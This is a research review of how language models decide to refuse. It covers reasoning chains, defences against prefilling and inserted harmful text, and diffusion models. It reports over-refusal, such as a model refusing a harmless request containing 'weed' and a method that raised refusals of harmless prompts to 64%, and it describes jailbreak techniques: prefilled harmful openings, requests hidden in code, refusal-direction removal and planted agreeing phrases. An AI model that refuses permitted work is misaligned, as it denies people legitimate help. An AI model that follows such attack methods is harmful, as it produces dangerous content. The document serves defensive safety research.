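A chain of thought can seem to switch between refusing and complying, for example by describing a request as dangerous and then suggesting that the user may be a researcher. To find such switches, Ri and colleagues had three other language models label each sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. They used four chains for each of 500 prompts. Between 15% and 34% of the chains, depending on the reasoning model, switched at least once.

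The researchers sampled 100 final replies from the chain before each switch and 100 from just after it. They called the outcome locked if at least 95% of the replies sampled before the switch agreed. About 74% of switches came when the outcome was locked. Between 71% and 92% of switches had no statistically significant effect. Qwen3-8B, for example, averaged 1.2 switches per chain, but only 0.1 with a significant effect.

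With 100 replies on each side, this test would usually miss a shift from 50% to 60%, so some of the switches counted as empty may have had small effects. Significant effects were in the expected direction 87% to 98% of the time. Real deliberation therefore seems to be rare in these models rather than absent.

The researchers also compared replies with and without a chain of thought, using 32 samples of each. Thinking changed the majority outcome for 3% to 30% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. No model improved on both harmful and harmless prompts. Three of the models generally complied more with both kinds when allowed to think, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both. Forcing the models to think past their usual stopping point made little further difference.

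### How far the two studies conflict

The two studies looked at different prompts. Yamaguchi and colleagues selected prompts whose outcome varied from chain to chain, so the prompt alone couldn't determine the outcome. Such prompts may be rare. The average standard deviation for GPT-OSS-20B was 0.045, so at most about 10% of its prompts can have reached the 0.43 threshold for selection. For the distilled Llama model, up to about half could have. Ri and colleagues pooled prompts whether or not their outcome varied, so prompts with a consistent outcome could dominate their results.

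The chain can also affect the outcome even when a probe predicts it well from the prompt, as in the example of the bookshop assistant. Suppose 76 of 100 prompts always have the same outcome, and the other 24 depend on the chain, with both outcomes equally likely. Someone who knew everything about the prompts but nothing about the chains would be right about the 76 and, on average, half of the other 24. That is 88%, the same as the best balanced accuracy in the study. The probe's errors may have other causes, so the true share of prompts that depend on the chain could be much smaller.

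The identity theft example shows why a first-token probe can't predict all the variation in scores. The five openings that Yamaguchi and colleagues tested for that prompt all began "Okay, so". The model's activations at the first token are therefore identical in all five cases, and any probe must make the same prediction, even though the average scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.98.

The studies also differ in what the model does after its chain is cut. Yamaguchi and colleagues let the model finish its thinking after each cut. Ri and colleagues appear to have made it reply immediately, since they describe sampling final replies from shortened chains. A model might consistently refuse when made to reply a fifth of the way through its thinking, but sometimes comply if allowed to continue. Agreement among immediate replies therefore doesn't show that *q*, which is defined for a model that is free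 to continue, has reached 0 or 1.

Both sets of results are consistent with the prompt settling most cases and the chain mattering in a minority whose size depends on the model. They are harder to reconcile on GPT-OSS-20B, the only model whose chains both studies cut short. Its outcomes settled gradually in one study and mostly within the first fifth of the chain in the other. Running sentence-level resampling on all the prompts, not just the variable ones, would show how much of that difference comes from prompt selection.

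### A drop just before the reply

In an earlier study, *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found a change at the other end of the chain, just before the reply. They trained a probe to separate refusals of harmful requests from normal replies to ordinary ones, then applied it to every token of reasoning models' chains. In models with poor safety training, the refusal score rose during the chain and stayed high, then dropped sharply over the last few tokens, which are mostly the fixed tokens that close the chain. Models with better safety training, such as Phi-4-Reasoning, showed little or no drop.

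Yin and colleagues conclude that the weaker models are on course to refuse until something suppresses the refusal at the last moment. They traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, and switching off 3% of the heads reduced the rate of harmful answers to below 10%. But they switched the heads off at every position, so the result doesn't show that the outcome changed in the last few tokens.

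The probe may also have partly learned to recognise harmful subject matter rather than an intention to refuse, because all its examples of refusal involved harmful requests and all its examples of compliance involved ordinary ones. A chain about a harmful request would then score high even if the model was going to comply. The finding that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately makes this more plausible.

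This reading would also resolve an apparent conflict with Ri and colleagues, whose probe, trained on what the model eventually did with difficult prompts, could often predict compliance from the first token. The late drop could be the point where the activations shift from representing harm to representing the expected outcome, rather than the point where the model changes its decision.

Yin and colleagues used this drop to choose training data, picking the 700 of about 40,000 safety examples on which the refusal score fell most. Training the distilled Llama model on these reduced its rate of harmful answers on one test set from 32.0% to 5.0%, compared with 2.5% after training on the full set. A small amount of training was therefore almost enough to make the model refuse requests it already detected as harmful.

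### Teaching models to reason about safety rules

If the chain gives a model room to deliberate, training could teach it what to consider. In OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), the company described teaching its reasoning models the text of its safety rules and training them to reason about those rules before answering. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, describe the usual procedure for passing this skill to another model:

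1. A strong reasoning model receives a prompt together with the relevant safety rules, and writes a chain and a reply.
2. A second model filters out bad examples.
3. The developer removes the rules from the prompts and trains the new model to imitate the remaining chains and replies, so that it has to recall the rules itself.
4. Reinforcement learning often follows.

Pathmanathan and Huang trained six models on reasoning chains from seven reasoning models, some smaller than the models being trained. They then sampled eight responses to each harmful prompt. For many prompts where a single sample had been unsafe, more than half of the eight responses were safe. The trained models had learned to reason about safety, but *q* was still far from 1 for these prompts.

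In the unsafe responses, token probabilities and activations were closer to those of the original model, before this training, than they were in the safe responses. The researchers therefore selected whichever of the eight responses had final activations least like the original model's. This reduced the success rate of jailbreaks by 28% to 35% on average, depending on the test set, but scores on mathematics and general knowledge also fell by about a tenth. Some of the benefit persisted after reinforcement learning.

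Reasoning about rules can also make a model too cautious. *STAR-1* (2025) is a public set of 1,000 training examples of such reasoning, with written rules for eight categories of harm. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model trained on STAR-1 that refused a harmless request because it contained the word "weed".

Ri and colleagues tested this approach and eight other defences. Three of the nine add safety text while the model is thinking, and the other six train the model further. The table shows results for three of the nine defences and for no defence. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful prompts the model complied with, followed by the percentage of harmless prompts it refused.

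| Defence | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-Reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9 / 6.0 | 47.3 / 38.5 | 26.5 / 44.9 |
| A sentence about safety at the start of the chain | 68.2 / 13.5 | 31.9 / 71.9 | 22.5 / 48.8 |
| Training on *STAR-1* | 41.0 / 45.5 | 35.8 / 45.3 | 71.7 / 14.8 |
| Training on the model's own safe chains | 30.9 / 44.6 | 40.8 / 40.8 | 18.8 / 52.3 |

None of the nine defences reduced both harmful compliance and over-refusal in any of the four models. Most reduced harmful compliance but increased over-refusal. Improving both is a strict standard for Qwen3-8B, which started with so little over-refusal that almost any gain in safety would raise it. Training Qwen3-8B on its own safe reasoning chains cut harmful compliance by 56 percentage points and raised over-refusal by 39, which some developers might accept. The result for GPT-OSS-20B is more worrying, because it had already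 learned to reason about safety rules, and training it to imitate chains from another source almost tripled its harmful compliance.

The defences also didn't make the chains more deliberative by the researchers' measure. Adding safety text while the model was thinking usually reduced the number of switches between refusal and compliance, including those that affected the outcome. Training on the model's own chains had the same effect. Training on chains from other sources made the outcome harder to predict from the first token, but didn't consistently increase the number of switches that affected it. Fewer switches aren't necessarily worse, because a model that judged every request correctly and immediately would have no reason to switch.

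These tests covered models of up to 20 billion parameters. *SAVeR²*, published in November 2026, applied safety training to the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion. The paper reports safer reasoning and a better balance between safety and over-refusal when the training data also include harmless requests.

### Deciding earlier, or exploring first

In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that distilled DeepSeek models were much safer with the chain of thought switched off, so they trained reasoning models to decide whether to refuse before the chain begins. They first trained a small classifier to predict which requests a safe model refuses. They then trained the reasoning model so that its activations before the chain, averaged over the whole prompt, predict the same decisions. They also trained it to refuse harmful requests immediately and to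 think only about harmless ones.

Across six models, this reduced the rate of harmful answers on one set of prompts from 26–67% to 3–7% and left reasoning ability about the same. But it puts the refusal back at the very start of the response. If these models resemble ordinary chat models, someone could bypass that refusal by supplying the beginning of the response.

Kim and Kumar (2026) want the model to use its chain of thought more in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*. They gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four reasoning models and found that the chains rarely explored a harmful answer. When a chain did become harmful, the reply usually did too. In mathematics, by contrast, reasoning models often follow a wrong idea, notice the mistake and recover.

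They therefore trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to explore harmful ideas in its chain and still give a safe reply. For harmful prompts, an automatic classifier scores the harmfulness of each part from 0 to 1, and the rewards are

reward for the chain = min(harmfulness of the chain, 0.3)

reward for the reply = 1 − harmfulness of the reply

The chain's reward is capped at 0.3, so a chain that scores 0.6 earns only 0.3. A reply that scores 0.05 earns 0.95. Each reward applies only to the tokens in its own part of the response, either the chain or the reply. When the researchers instead gave every token the combined reward, the chains became more and more harmful, and the model's answers to harmless requests became less helpful.

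The finished model had the best balance of safety and over-refusal among the tested open models of its size. It also resisted attacks that supply harmful reasoning at the start of the chain, presumably because it was trained to return from such reasoning to a safe reply. However, the chain itself can contain harmful material, and anyone running an open-weight model can read it. In one example, the model works through the steps of a blackmail plan before it refuses.

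## Can training keep refusal active through the whole response?

Training can make a model much more likely to refuse after its response has begun with harmful text. So far, this protection weakens when the harmful text is longer than in the training examples, or appears in a different place or form.

### Recovery examples

The simplest method trains the model to refuse after it has begun a harmful answer, which ordinary safety training leaves out. In 2024, Qi and colleagues did this with "safety recovery examples". Each one contains a harmful request *x*, the first *k* tokens of a harmful answer *h*, and a refusal *r*, and the model learns to write *r* after those tokens. In their illustration, the response gives the first step of bomb-making instructions and then, without a full stop, continues with "I cannot fulfill your request".

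The training minimises

0.2 × E[ −log P(r | x, first *k* tokens of h) ] + 0.8 × E[ −log P(y | z) ]

where E is the average over examples. In the second term, *z* is a harmless instruction and *y* is the original model's answer to it, which keeps the model's ordinary behaviour in place. In half of the recovery examples, *k* is 0, which makes them ordinary refusals. In the other half, *k* is a random number from 1 to 100.

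Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat this way with 256 harmful requests. When the first 5 tokens of a harmful response were supplied, the share of harmful responses fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and with 40 tokens it fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. With no tokens supplied, sampling under many settings produced harmful answers to 11.3% of the instructions, down from 54.9%.

More safety training of the usual kind doesn't keep refusal active through the whole response. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that further training on ordinary refusals raised the success rate of prefilling attacks on Llama-2 from 30.1% to 64.5%. When harmful beginnings were added to the same data, the rate fell to 0.2%. In Llama 3 8B, the rate was 86.8% at first, 82.7% after training on ordinary refusals and 3.0% with harmful beginnings added.

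Qi and colleagues tested prefills of up to 40 tokens, well within the 100-token range used in training. *Any-Depth Alignment* reports that with a 500-token prefill, a recovery-trained Gemma 2 9B refused 47.0% to 61.3% of the time, depending on the test set, compared with 0% to 1.3% for the unmodified model. If Gemma's training examples also stopped at 100 tokens, that prefill was five times as long as any it was trained on.

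The paper's conclusion that recovery training only pushes the failure point deeper seems too pessimistic. The model still refused about half the time at 500 tokens, where a model that had learned to recover only within the first 100 should have refused almost nothing. It must therefore have learned something about harmful text in general, though not reliably.

The test also counted only refusals within the next 50 tokens, so the published 55% doesn't show how often the model would eventually refuse. If the model had an independent 55% chance of refusing in every stretch of 50 tokens, it would refuse within 200 tokens 96% of the time (1 − 0.45⁴). If it would never have recovered from the other 45% of the harmful answers, the rate would stay at 55% however long the test ran.

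The ability to recover is also easily lost. After 50 steps of training on harmless instructions, the recovery-trained Gemma's refusal rate at a depth of 100 tokens fell from 90% to 10%. Qi and colleagues had found that recovery training reduced how much safety Llama-2 lost during harmless fine-tuning, so perhaps later refusals disappear before refusals at the start of a response.

### Practising the switch at every position

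Each recovery example contains only one switch from harmful text to a refusal. Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, added training on that switch at every position. They had first given Llama-3-8B-Instruct 800 prompts from several kinds of attack and recorded where it refused. A refusal word appeared within the first five tokens of 478 responses, and later in only 2.

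Their training minimises

−E[ log P(r | x, first *k* tokens of h) ] − E[ Σ_t log P("sorry" | x, h up to position *t*) ]

The first term is a recovery example in which *k* can be anything up to the full length of the harmful answer. The second term, which resembles the recovery penalty Young proposes, trains the model to predict "sorry" at every position of that answer. A harmful answer of 300 tokens therefore gives the model 300 positions at which to practice switching to a refusal. Neither term rewards the model for writing the harmful tokens.

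The researchers used 3,000 harmful requests and 60,000 ordinary examples. After this training, six attacks on Llama 3 70B succeeded 8.8% of the time on average, compared with 70.6% after ordinary safety training. The table shows what each term contributed against three of the attacks. The first removes the chat formatting so that the model continues the request like any other text. In the second, the model completes a program, and the harmful request only emerges as it writes the code. In the third, another language model keeps rewriting the request.

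| Training | No chat formatting | Request hidden in code | Rewritten request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 95.0% | 86.0% | 76.0% |
| With recovery examples | 25.0% | 88.0% | 78.0% |
| With "sorry" at every position | 5.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% |
| With both | 4.0% | 21.5% | 24.0% |

The recovery examples covered every position in the harmful answers, but they didn't help against requests hidden in code. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to how different code is from the training data. DPO on the same safe and harmful responses didn't help either, so exposing a model to harmful answers isn't enough to defend against this attack.

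The code attack also shows why a model might need to refuse late. The model may not have enough information at the first token to recognise the request as harmful, so a better refusal opening wouldn't solve the problem.

The trained models refused later in the response. With ordinary safety training, 20% of the refusal words in safe responses came after the start of the response, compared with 50% to 55% with the new methods. With "sorry" training, 22.3% of responses had a refusal word after the 30th token. In almost all cases, the model refused before it had given any harmful steps.

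If training targets a single word, the model might write "sorry" and then answer anyway. The researchers tested this by starting the model's response with an apology, a refusal and then an offer to answer regardless. The model stayed safe on every request, but the test used only one wording of that opening.

### Training without the refusal direction

Xie and colleagues changed the model's activations during training as well as the text. At random layers and tokens, they removed the refusal direction, and they trained the model to refuse anyway. If *h* is now the list of activations and *u* is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, they replaced *h* with

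h′ = h − Q × M × (u·h) u

For each layer, Q is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0. For each token at that layer, M is also 1 with probability *p*. The direction is removed only where both are 1, which is a quarter of the layer-token combinations when *p* = 0.5. The model has to learn to refuse even when part of its usual signal is missing.

The full method also includes harmful beginnings of 20 to 25 tokens. The researchers tested the two parts separately in Llama 3 8B. The table gives the success rates of two attacks, one that removes the refusal direction while the model responds and one that uses prefilling.

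| Further training | Direction removed | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 86.8% |
| Ordinary refusals | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| Harmful beginnings | 77.7% | 3.0% |
| Random removal of the direction | 0.0% | 83.7% |
| Both | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Each kind of training protected the model against the attack it resembled and did little against the other. A model can therefore keep refusing when its activations are interfered with, yet stop refusing after a few harmful words. This is strong evidence that spreading refusal through a network doesn't keep it active through the whole response.

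The combined method also reduced the success rate of requests hidden in code from 87.1% to 0.2% in Llama 3 8B, but these requests still succeeded 73.5% of the time in Mistral 7B. Xie and colleagues report a single success rate for prefilling rather than one for each depth, so their results don't show how well the protection lasts beyond the 20 to 25 tokens used in training.

### Harmful text in the middle of a refusal

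Prefilling tests harmful text only at the start of a response. Lyu and colleagues, who had shown that a harmful passage inside a refusal can also redirect a model, turned this attack into a training method:

1. Take a refusal and the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer to the same request.
2. Cut the refusal off at 32 random positions and add the harmful passage at each cut.
3. Find the version after which the model most strongly favours continuing the harmful answer.
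4. Train the model to write the original refusal after that version.

The score for the third step is

Φ = H − R

H is the average log-probability per token of the next part of the harmful answer. R is the same average for the most likely of four short refusals. If H is −1 and R is −3, then Φ is 2, and the harmful continuation is about 7.4 (e²) times as probable per token as the refusal.

The researchers compared this with training on ordinary refusals and on recovery examples with 50 harmful tokens. The table shows how often Llama-2-7B-Chat gave a harmful response after 25 or 100 harmful tokens.

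| Training | In a refusal, 25 tokens | In a refusal, 100 tokens | At the start, 25 tokens | At the start, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 76.6% | 85.8% | 75.3% | 84.3% |
| Recovery examples | 18.4% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 20.9% |
| Worst insertions | 2.7% | 5.9% | 6.5% | 21.2% |

Both methods helped at positions not covered in training. Recovery examples reduced the success rate of 25-token insertions from 76.6% to 18.4%, even though the harmful text in those examples always came at the start of the response. This large an improvement means the model had learned to recover at more than one position.

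But in Gemma 2 9B, training on insertions protected the start of the response less well than training on recovery examples did. With 25 harmful tokens supplied there, the model gave harmful responses 13.8% of the time after insertion training and 7.1% after recovery training. In Llama-3.1-8B, insertion training did slightly worse than recovery training with 25 tokens at the start (1.6% against 1.3%) but better with 100 (23.1% against 29.0%). Training on both kinds of example might avoid this trade-off, but the model would still be weaker against longer harmful passages, since both methods did worse as the passage grew beyond the 50 tokens used in training.

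### Preference training in stages

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, didn't train models to recover from harmful text at all. They used DPO, which compares a safe response *r* with an unsafe one *h*, and changed the order of the training examples. The loss for each pair is

−log σ( β × [ log P(r)/P_ref(r) − log P(h)/P_ref(h) ] )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), β is a constant and P_ref comes from a fixed reference model. As the model learns to favour the safe response, the bracket grows and the training signal weakens.

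Kumar and colleagues sorted the pairs from easy to hard, counting a pair as easy if the untrained model's own answer resembled the safe response more than the unsafe one. They trained in three stages and made the current model the new reference after each of the first two, which reset the bracket to zero and restored the training signal. Within each stage, they introduced harder pairs gradually, so about half of the pairs were available a quarter of the way through.

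To measure the effect at each position, the researchers took unsafe responses and calculated

δ(t) = log P_before(token *t*) − log P_after(token *t*)

This suppression averaged 3.3 after ordinary DPO and 9.0 after the staged version, across positions 20 to 100 and three models. The probability of a typical token fell by a factor of about 27 with ordinary DPO and about 8,100 with the staged version.

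This is a large change far beyond the opening, but suppressing one unsafe token doesn't make a refusal likely. The probability could shift to a different harmful wording or to nonsense. Changing the reference also lets the model move further from its starting point, so we should expect some increase in suppression. A comparison with harmless responses would show how much of the change is specific to harm, but the researchers measured only unsafe ones.

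Prefilling tests this more directly. With 20 harmful tokens supplied, the attack success rate fell from 60.0% after ordinary DPO to 23.5% in Qwen3-8B, from 41.6% to 29.1% in Llama 3 8B, and from 34.2% to 15.3% in Yi-1.5-9B. On average, the success rate halved while suppression nearly tripled. Llama-2 trained on recovery examples had a rate of only 3.4% at the same depth, but the comparison is rough because Kumar and colleagues started from models whose refusals had been removed.

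Their study is more informative about unfamiliar requests. They looked separately at types of harm that each made up less than 5% of the training data. For these, the rate of harmful responses fell from 29.7% with ordinary DPO to 7.5% with the staged version. For the more common types, it fell from 16.5% to 4.4%. Both rates fell by about three quarters, so the benefit carried over to types the model had rarely seen. But these were direct requests with no harmful text supplied, so this result doesn't show whether recovery from such text carries over too.

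### What the training costs

A model trained to refuse at any point in its response may also refuse harmless requests. The table shows the measured side effects. Each pair gives the comparison model's result first. The over-refusal results come from XSTest, and the fourth row also includes prompts from a similar set.

| Method and model | Compared with | Over-refusal | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
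| Recovery examples, Llama-2 7B | Original model | Not reported | Win rate 51.8% → 49.5% |
| Recovery examples, Gemma 2 9B | Original model | 14.0% → 12.8% | Not reported |
| "Sorry" at every position and recovery examples, Llama 3 70B | Ordinary safety training | 18.8% → 64.0% | Mathematics 78.6% → 77.6%; knowledge 70.2% → 70.4% |
| Direction removal and harmful beginnings, Llama 3 8B | Ordinary refusal training | 39.5% → 28.5% | Mathematics 70.5% → 72.4%; conversation 6.27 → 5.94 out of 10 |
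| Staged DPO, three models | Ordinary DPO | 0–1.6% → 0–1.1% | Knowledge down 0.9 to 3.0 points |

Lyu and colleagues' main experiments measure neither cost, so it isn't clear what the gains from insertion training are worth.

The largest side effect is the rise in over-refusal to 64.0% after training on "sorry" at every position. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) propose that over-refusal in general arises because safety training teaches a model to associate refusal with features of harmful requests, including features that are harmless in themselves. For example, "How do I kill a Python program?" shares a verb with a request about murder. Training on "sorry" at every position may strengthen these associations because the model sees many more examples of them.

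Yuan and colleagues reduced over-refusal from 64.0% to 18.0% by adding 200 examples from XSTest to the training data, but the average success rate of attacks rose from 8.8% to 13.2%. They measured over-refusal on the remaining XSTest examples, so the improvement on other harmless requests may be smaller.

Making refusal deeper doesn't always increase over-refusal. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, adding harmful beginnings to ordinary refusal training cut over-refusal from 39.5% to 20.0%. Over-refusal then rose as they removed the refusal direction more often, to 28.5% at *p* = 0.5 and 49.5% at *p* = 1. But *Any-Depth Alignment* found that recovery training increased over-refusal in Llama-2, so the effect seems to depend on the model and the other training data.

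### Does it help to put the reasons first?

Training on refusals that start with reasons might be another way to spread the decision, if such refusals depend less on any one word. The closest evidence comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who compared ordinary fine-tuning with fine-tuning on answers that give safety reasoning before the decision.

The reasoning helped much less on 2,000 jailbreaks from the WildJailbreak set than on StrongREJECT. The rate of harmful answers fell only from 47.8% to 45.3% in Llama and from 44.2% to 38.6% in Gemma, and it rose slightly in Qwen, from 35.3% to 36.6%. The reasoning may also have made Gemma less accurate on knowledge questions. Gemma answered 40–44% of 200 such questions correctly after this training, compared with 53–55% after ordinary fine-tuning.

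These results provide little evidence about whether the order of reasons and refusal matters. The researchers added reasoning instead of moving it, so any benefit could come from the extra content. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning as an analysis of the request, not as an explanation for the user.

The study also doesn't measure how far into the response refusal stays active, because its attacks change the prompt and never supply part of the response. The refusal signal built up more gradually across the layers in two of the models, but Xie and colleagues' results show that a more robust signal inside the network doesn't necessarily help against prefilling.

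Giving reasons before refusing may not make the refusal depend less on a few tokens. Ma and colleagues' models assessed the request first, but the short decision that followed still largely determined the outcome.

Researchers could test this directly by writing each refusal twice with the same sentences, once with "I can't help with that" at the start and once with it at the end, and training a separate copy of the model on each version. They would need to do this both with and without harmful beginnings in the training data, because copies trained without them would get no practice at recovering. They could then insert the same harmful passages at the same positions in both copies' responses and compare how much *q*, the probability that the response ends as a refusal, falls. If the reasons-first hypothesis is right, *q* should fall less for the copy that gives its reasons first.

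### What would count as spread

If short prefill attacks rarely succeed, that shows only that the model can recover near the start of a response. To find out whether it can still refuse later, researchers need to test harmful prefills much longer than those used in training. If the training examples contain up to 100 harmful tokens, the tests might use 50, 100, 500 and 2,000, and let the model continue for several hundred tokens each time. The tests should also place harmful passages in the middle of refusals and of answers that began harmlessly, because a model that recovers near the start may not recover elsewhere.

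The same tests should include unfamiliar requests. Researchers could leave whole types of harm and unusual formats, such as code, out of training, then test the model on those requests with long harmful beginnings already supplied for its responses. A model that recovers in these cases has probably learned to respond to harm rather than to patterns in its training examples.

Each harmful test also needs a harmless counterpart of the same length, such as a history lesson about poisonings or a guide to recognising fraud. Over-refusal tests like XSTest use short requests that sound alarming, so they may not show whether a model breaks off long harmless answers partway through. Even a 0.01% chance of switching to a refusal at each token would interrupt about 5% of harmless answers that are 500 tokens long.

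## Do models that do not write left to right refuse differently?

Diffusion language models can fill in a response in any order, but they still tend to decide early whether to refuse. "Early" can mean an early step in generation or an early position in the response, because the words a model chooses first may appear anywhere in the response. Experiments that separate the two suggest that both matter.

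### How a diffusion model writes

Most studies of refusal in models that do not write left to right use masked diffusion models. Such a model starts with a response of fixed length in which every token is a mask, a placeholder for a missing token. At each step, the model predicts a token for every masked position at once, using any text already in place on either side. The software keeps a few of these predictions, usually the most probable ones, and masks the others again. The kept tokens, called committed tokens, normally do not change later. A 128-token response written in 32 steps gains four tokens per step on average.

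Developers train a diffusion language model by hiding a random share of the tokens in a text and having the model restore them. LLaDA, which has 8 billion parameters, was trained this way from scratch, while Dream, which has 7 billion, started from Qwen2.5 7B, an ordinary left-to-right model. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), the paper that introduced LLaDA, describes a compromise in which the model writes blocks of text from left to right but fills in the tokens within each block in any order.

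*Where to Start Alignment?* (Xie, Song and Luo, 2026) illustrates the difference between steps and positions with a refusal by LLaDA. The model first commits "sorry" in the third position, then fills in "I" and "am" before it.

The explanations for early refusal lead to different predictions for models that do not write left to right. If refusal depends on the opening only because models write from left to right, the opening should matter no more than other positions in these models. If the tokens a model chooses first settle the outcome, early steps should matter wherever those tokens appear in the response. If the cause is that example refusals begin with "I'm sorry", early positions should still matter.

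Diffusion models often write roughly from left to right, which makes them an imperfect comparison with models that always do. When Xie, Song and Luo had LLaDA write 128 tokens in 32 steps, the average position of the new tokens rose almost linearly with each step. *Why Diffusion Language Models Struggle with Truly Parallel (Non-Autoregressive) Decoding?* (2026) measures this tendency by the share of steps at which the model fills the leftmost remaining mask, so strict left-to-right writing scores 1.

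Researchers disagree about whether LLaDA or Dream writes more sequentially. *Lost in Diffusion* (2026) describes LLaDA as nearly sequential and Dream as more flexible, but *Rethinking the Generation Order of Block Diffusion Language Models* (2026) finds Dream generally more sequential on programming problems. The order probably depends on the task and the settings. Still, in ordinary use both models mostly fill early positions in early steps, so only an intervention can separate position from step.

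### Planting a phrase in the response

*Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examines refusal across steps and positions in LLaDA and Dream. The aligned models refuse much as left-to-right models do. On StrongREJECT, 97% of LLaDA's safe responses followed the pattern "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that". The words "sorry" and "can't" were most often the top prediction within the first 8% of steps and the first 2% to 8% of positions.

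To separate the two, the researchers placed a phrase at different positions in the masked response before the first step. The phrase was either an agreement to help that promised a list of steps, or an apology and refusal. The table gives the percentage of responses that a safety classifier judged harmful.

| Position of the phrase | Agreeing phrase: aligned LLaDA | Agreeing phrase: aligned Dream | Refusing phrase: base LLaDA | Refusing phrase: base Dream |
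|---|---|---|---|---|
| No phrase | 1.3 | 1.9 | 86.3 | 66.5 |
| Start | 93.9 | 74.1 | 7.7 | 10.9 |
| 12.5% of the way through | 71.9 | 31.6 | 16.6 | 24.6 |
| 25% | 51.1 | 20.4 | 35.1 | 35.8 |
| 50% | 38.3 | 5.1 | 35.5 | 48.6 |
| 75% | 29.7 | 5.1 | 41.9 | 60.4 |

An agreeing phrase has the most effect at the opening of a response, even in a model that doesn't have to write the opening first. But one placed three quarters of the way through raised LLaDA's rate of harmful responses from 1.3% to 29.7%. Dream, which began as a left-to-right model, was much less sensitive to an agreeing phrase in the second half of the response.

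A planted phrase can also change the text before it, which is impossible in a left-to-right model. In one example, a base model introduced the refusing phrase with "Here's a possible response from the chatbot". In another, the aligned model wrote a refusal before the agreeing phrase and harmful instructions after it.

Part of the decline with position may come from lack of space. In a 128-token response, a phrase starting at the 75% mark and any harmful text after it must fit in about 32 tokens. The phrase was also in place before the first step in every run, so the experiment varies only position and can't show whether the same phrase would have had less effect if inserted at a later step.

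Xie, Song and Luo reached the opposite conclusion about position. They planted phrases in LLaDA's responses to 100 harmful questions, and attacks succeeded more often when the phrase came later, up to the 160th token. After an agreeing phrase at the start, the model often still refused. However, the wording changed along with the position, from phrases such as "Sure, here is" at the start to phrases such as "The next step is" further on. Wang and colleagues' comparison of positions is more reliable because they used the same phrase at every position, although their shorter responses left less room after the late phrases.

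### Changing the step

In *DiffuGuard*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2025) gave LLaDA jailbreak prompts and always set the first token of the response to "Sorry", but varied the step at which they set it (1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of 64). Setting the token earlier reduced harmful responses more.

Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on 100 harmful prompts, some of them with jailbreaks. At a chosen step, they looked for a masked position where "sorry" or "can't" was the top prediction and filled in that word. In the base models, doing this at the earliest steps reduced harmful responses, but doing it after step 8 had little effect. In the aligned models, the benefit had mostly disappeared by steps 16 to 32.

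Their test probably exaggerates the decline. The researchers left a response alone if neither word was the top prediction anywhere, and they may have had fewer chances to intervene at later steps. *DiffuGuard* avoids this problem by always inserting the word. In both experiments, though, a word inserted late has less text left to influence, so its effect would shrink even if the model were equally responsive at every step.

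Safety training also seems to have its largest effect in the early steps. *A2D* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) compared aligned and base versions of LLaDA on harmful answers to 150 prompts, with the answers filled in from left to right, by confidence or in random order. In all three cases, the KL divergence between the models was high in the first few steps and then fell quickly. In random order, the first tokens filled in can be anywhere in the response, so the high divergence can't be limited to the opening positions.

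This fits Young's argument that training acts on whichever tokens settle the outcome. But some of the early divergence may reflect length rather than refusal. LLaDA fills unused space with end-of-text tokens, so a model that is likely to give a short refusal should predict them at most positions. The aligned and base models would then differ almost everywhere until enough of the harmful answer had been filled in.

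Early commitment therefore persists when a model can write in any order. Some of it shifts to the first generation steps, but the opening positions of the response still have their own influence. Autoregressive consistency, the tendency to continue a response the way it began, may be a special case of a tendency to fit new text to whatever is already there.

### Refusal words that the software discards

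In a diffusion model, a refusal word can be the top prediction at some position without entering the response, because the software may mask that position again. Wang and colleagues studied how often this happens before the model gives a harmful answer.

They first built a set of refusal tokens for each model. For every token *v*, they calculated

s(v) = average of [ p_aligned(v) − p_base(v) ]

over harmful prompts, the first 8 steps and the first 8 positions. They took tokens with high scores that were also among the aligned model's 50 most probable, then removed those that were common in responses to programming problems. LLaDA's ten leading tokens include "sorry", "cannot" and "unable", but also "but", "information" and "provide".

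The researchers then looked for these tokens in the first 16 positions. They counted a signal as active while the tokens' combined probability was above a threshold based on harmless prompts, and measured the longest unbroken run of active steps before the software committed a token.

| Model and outcome | Refusal token was a top prediction | Refusal token committed | Average longest run |
|---|---|---|---|
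| LLaDA, harmful answer | 98% | 4.1% | 7.4 steps |
| LLaDA, safe answer | 100% | 98% | 21.3 steps |
| Dream, harmful answer | 96% | 2% | 4.9 steps |
| Dream, safe answer | 100% | 100% | 18.8 steps |

Wang and colleagues conclude that harmful answers often follow a refusal signal that was too weak or brief to last. The 98% and 96% figures probably overstate how often the models came close to refusing, because the programming problems were a poor filter. Words like "but" and "information" are rare in code but common in ordinary answers. The difference in persistence is more convincing, but safe answers are mostly refusals, and refusal words should stay probable while a model writes a refusal.

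To test whether a lost signal matters, the researchers changed the software to commit refusal tokens sooner. Their method, refusal-aware early commitment, works only in the first 8 steps and 8 positions. It commits the most probable refusal token if, for three steps in a row,

- refusal tokens have a combined probability above the threshold, which is about 0.6% for LLaDA and 0.2% for Dream
- that probability exceeds the combined probability of words such as "Sure" and "Here" by at least 0.1 percentage points
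- a refusal token is among the position's most probable candidates.

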